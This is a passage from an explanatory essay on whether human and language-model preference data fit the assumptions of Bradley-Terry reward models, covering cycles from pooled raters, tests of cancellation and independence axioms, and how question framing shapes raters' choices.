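Pooling comparisons from different raters can create a cycle even if every rater has fixed, transitive preferences. If the three rankings above belong to three different people, each response beats the next one in the cycle in two-thirds of the pooled comparisons.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these rates to show the problem this causes in training. The log-odds are 0.69 for each pair and add up to 2.08 around the loop, but score differences around a loop must add up to zero. The Bradley-Terry model fits best when it gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true rates.

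Dong and colleagues call the difference excess loss and divide it into two parts:

- Embedding loss arises when a reward model's internal representation treats different responses as the same.
- Agreement cost arises when no scores can reproduce the remaining choice rates through the logistic formula.

The excess loss has two parts that move in opposite directions as the representation gets richer, because a model that distinguishes more responses also has more conflicting comparisons to fit. The paper proves lower limits for both parts. In its experiments, the total excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate richness.

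Even when preferences contain cycles, a representation that keeps everything in a simpler one and adds detail can't have a higher minimum loss. The reward model can give the same scores without using the added detail. Any increase in total loss must therefore come from something other than the cycles, such as incomplete fitting.

Agreement cost also reflects more than cycles, because inattentive raters can raise it above zero by breaking the product rule without creating any cycle.

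Dong and colleagues tested their theory on people's joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations. In all three datasets, agreement cost rose as the representation became richer. The researchers built the joke and sushi comparisons from each person's own ratings or rankings, which are transitive by construction, so any cycles in those comparisons come from pooling across people. They report how the losses change but not how many sets of three responses form cycles, so their results don't show how common cycles are in preferences between chatbot responses.

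The source of a cycle affects what a developer can do about it. Training separate reward models for groups of like-minded raters could remove cycles that come from pooling their choices. It wouldn't remove cycles in one person's choices, which would require a method that doesn't score responses individually, such as Nash learning.

### Independence and additivity

Transitive choices give a ranking, but additivity requires more. Karabatsos ran the broadest set of tests on people, applying his method to 16 axioms. He tested double and triple cancellation only on the memory experiment, where the results were no better than chance. Single cancellation held for 74 of the same 109 people (68%), compared with about 32% if every recall were decided by a coin toss. The memory data therefore support a consistent order but not an additive structure.

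In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum, 124 people chose between pairs of gambles, answering the same questions twice. One question tested a form of independence. The first gamble offered a 10% chance of $40 and a 10% chance of $44, and the second offered a 10% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $98. Both paid $2 the other 80% of the time. People later chose again with the $2 raised to $110 in both gambles. If the value of a gamble is a sum of contributions from its outcomes, this change shouldn't affect the choice.

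People made the same choice in 170 of 244 cases (70%). Error could explain the other 30%. If everyone had a fixed preference and chose against it 18% of the time, only about 70% of the pairs of choices would match.

Another of Birnbaum's questions produced a pattern that random error can't explain. The first gamble gave a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The second gave a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. The first is better, because raising some of the prizes in the second turns it into the first. People also saw the same two gambles with some outcomes split in two. For instance, the 90% chance of $96 appeared as a 5% chance and an 85% chance of $96.

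People switched from one gamble to the other in 167 of 245 cases (68%) when only the description changed, whereas coin tossing would produce a switch half the time. They chose the better gamble under both descriptions in only 54 cases (22%). This is a problem for using gambles to find the spacing of reward scores, because von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities depend on a gamble's probabilities and outcomes, not its description. Researchers who run the lottery check should describe each gamble in more than one way.

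People also sometimes fail to put a higher money value on the better of two options. In an experiment by Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues, 31 people said how much various gambles were worth to them. Karabatsos analysed 15 pairs of gambles that were identical except that one had a larger consolation prize. On average, only 69% of people put a higher value on the better gamble, while the rest gave it the same or a lower value. Labelers could make similar errors when they say how much they would pay for better chatbot responses, especially if they price each response separately instead of pricing the improvement.

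### Language models' own choices

Researchers can test language models on far more choices than people would tolerate. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk, and the model answered with a single letter.

The models scored at or near the maximum for transitivity and continuity. Continuity here means that if one portfolio gradually changes from worse than another to better than it, the model is indifferent between the two at some point. The models also reliably preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.

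They did worst on two tests of whether irrelevant features affect the choice. Label invariance requires a model to choose equally often between two identical portfolios labelled A and B. Odds invariance requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu. Buchanan and Foster score odds invariance as

2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the change in the log-odds. A perfect score is 1, and a change of one point in the log-odds gives 0.54.

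These results suggest that a model can rank options consistently even when the size of the gaps between them is unstable. Reward training treats the log-odds of choices as the differences between scores. If human choices show the same pattern, that would undermine the use of average reward but leave best-of-n sampling largely unaffected, because best-of-n depends only on the ranking.

But the results don't carry over to human raters. A language model calculates a number for each possible answer, called a logit, and picks an answer with probability proportional to

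exp(logit / temperature).

Within a single prompt, the log-odds between two answers equal the difference between their logits, divided by the temperature (a setting that controls randomness). Doubling the temperature halves these log-odds without changing the logits. The logistic formula and the equal size of the errors are built into the sampling procedure. People's errors come from misreading, fatigue and changes of mind, and these may not follow the same formula.

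The task was also much simpler than judging text. A model can rank portfolios consistently by applying one rule to two numbers, while a rater has to weigh many qualities of a response at once. Each of the twelve models is also a single chooser, whereas a reward model learns from a pool of people. The findings are more relevant to preference datasets in which language models supply the judgements, although those models still have to judge long responses.

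### How the question changes the structure

The structure of people's choices depends partly on how researchers collect them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change which formula fits people's choices without changing what people value. Participants compared short vehicle routes on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1, and reaching the goal added 50.

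Suppose two routes start six moves from the goal. The first goes three moves away from it and collects two coins, for a total of −1. The second goes three moves straight towards it and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Under the partial return model, people would compare these totals and choose the first route 88% of the time.

The regret model assumes that people compare how far each route falls short of the best possible result. The first vehicle is now nine moves from the goal and can finish with at most 40 points, while the second can finish with 44, the most available from the start if there are no other coins. The first route has a regret of 4 and the second has none, so the model predicts that people choose the first route only 2% of the time. Both models use the logistic link but apply it to different quantities.

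Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards a chosen preference model. Showing people the reward totals or the regret, or training them to use the model, made their choices follow it closely. But when people had to apply their training to a new task, their choices failed to conform to one of the models, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question also had significant effects, but not for every model and setting.

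The experiments show that a good fit can come from the instructions as well as from people's values. They don't show that asking a different question would change how well the Bradley-Terry model fits ordinary preference data, because the formulas largely coincide for a single chatbot response. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would train a system.

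Annotation guidelines could affect a conjoint test in the same way. If a developer tells raters to give points for accuracy and clarity and choose the response with the higher total, their choices should satisfy double cancellation because the rule is additive. Passing the test would show that raters followed the rule, but the resulting scale would measure the value of responses only if the developer had chosen the right points. Researchers should therefore report the instructions with the result and repeat the test with different instructions to see whether the spacing changes.

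### Cancellation tests on reward-model data

No one appears to have published a test of double cancellation on the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. One obstacle is a lack of repeated judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used datasets seldom include two ratings of the same output by the same person.

The datasets with some repetition still fall well short:

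- PRISM has 683 near-identical repeats, which are scattered across annotators and don't form a table.
- MultiPref has four judgements of each pair, so the observed choice rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.
- PluriHarms has up to 100 ratings of each prompt, but no comparisons between responses. Researchers could group annotators by strictness and test whether strictness and harmfulness combine additively, as psychologists do with ability and difficulty. Five groups would leave only about 20 judgements in each cell, with a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

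Chatbot Arena has an average of about 200 comparisons for each pair of language models, which is enough for a related test. Researchers could apply the response-by-response design to models instead of single responses, and reduce noise by choosing models that users have compared especially often.

This would test whether the leaderboard's scores for whole models have the structure the Bradley-Terry model requires. It would be much weaker evidence about scores for individual responses, because each win rate averages over many users and prompts. For example, the win rates of a model that is good at programming and bad at poetry could violate that structure even if every user's preferences on every prompt were additive.
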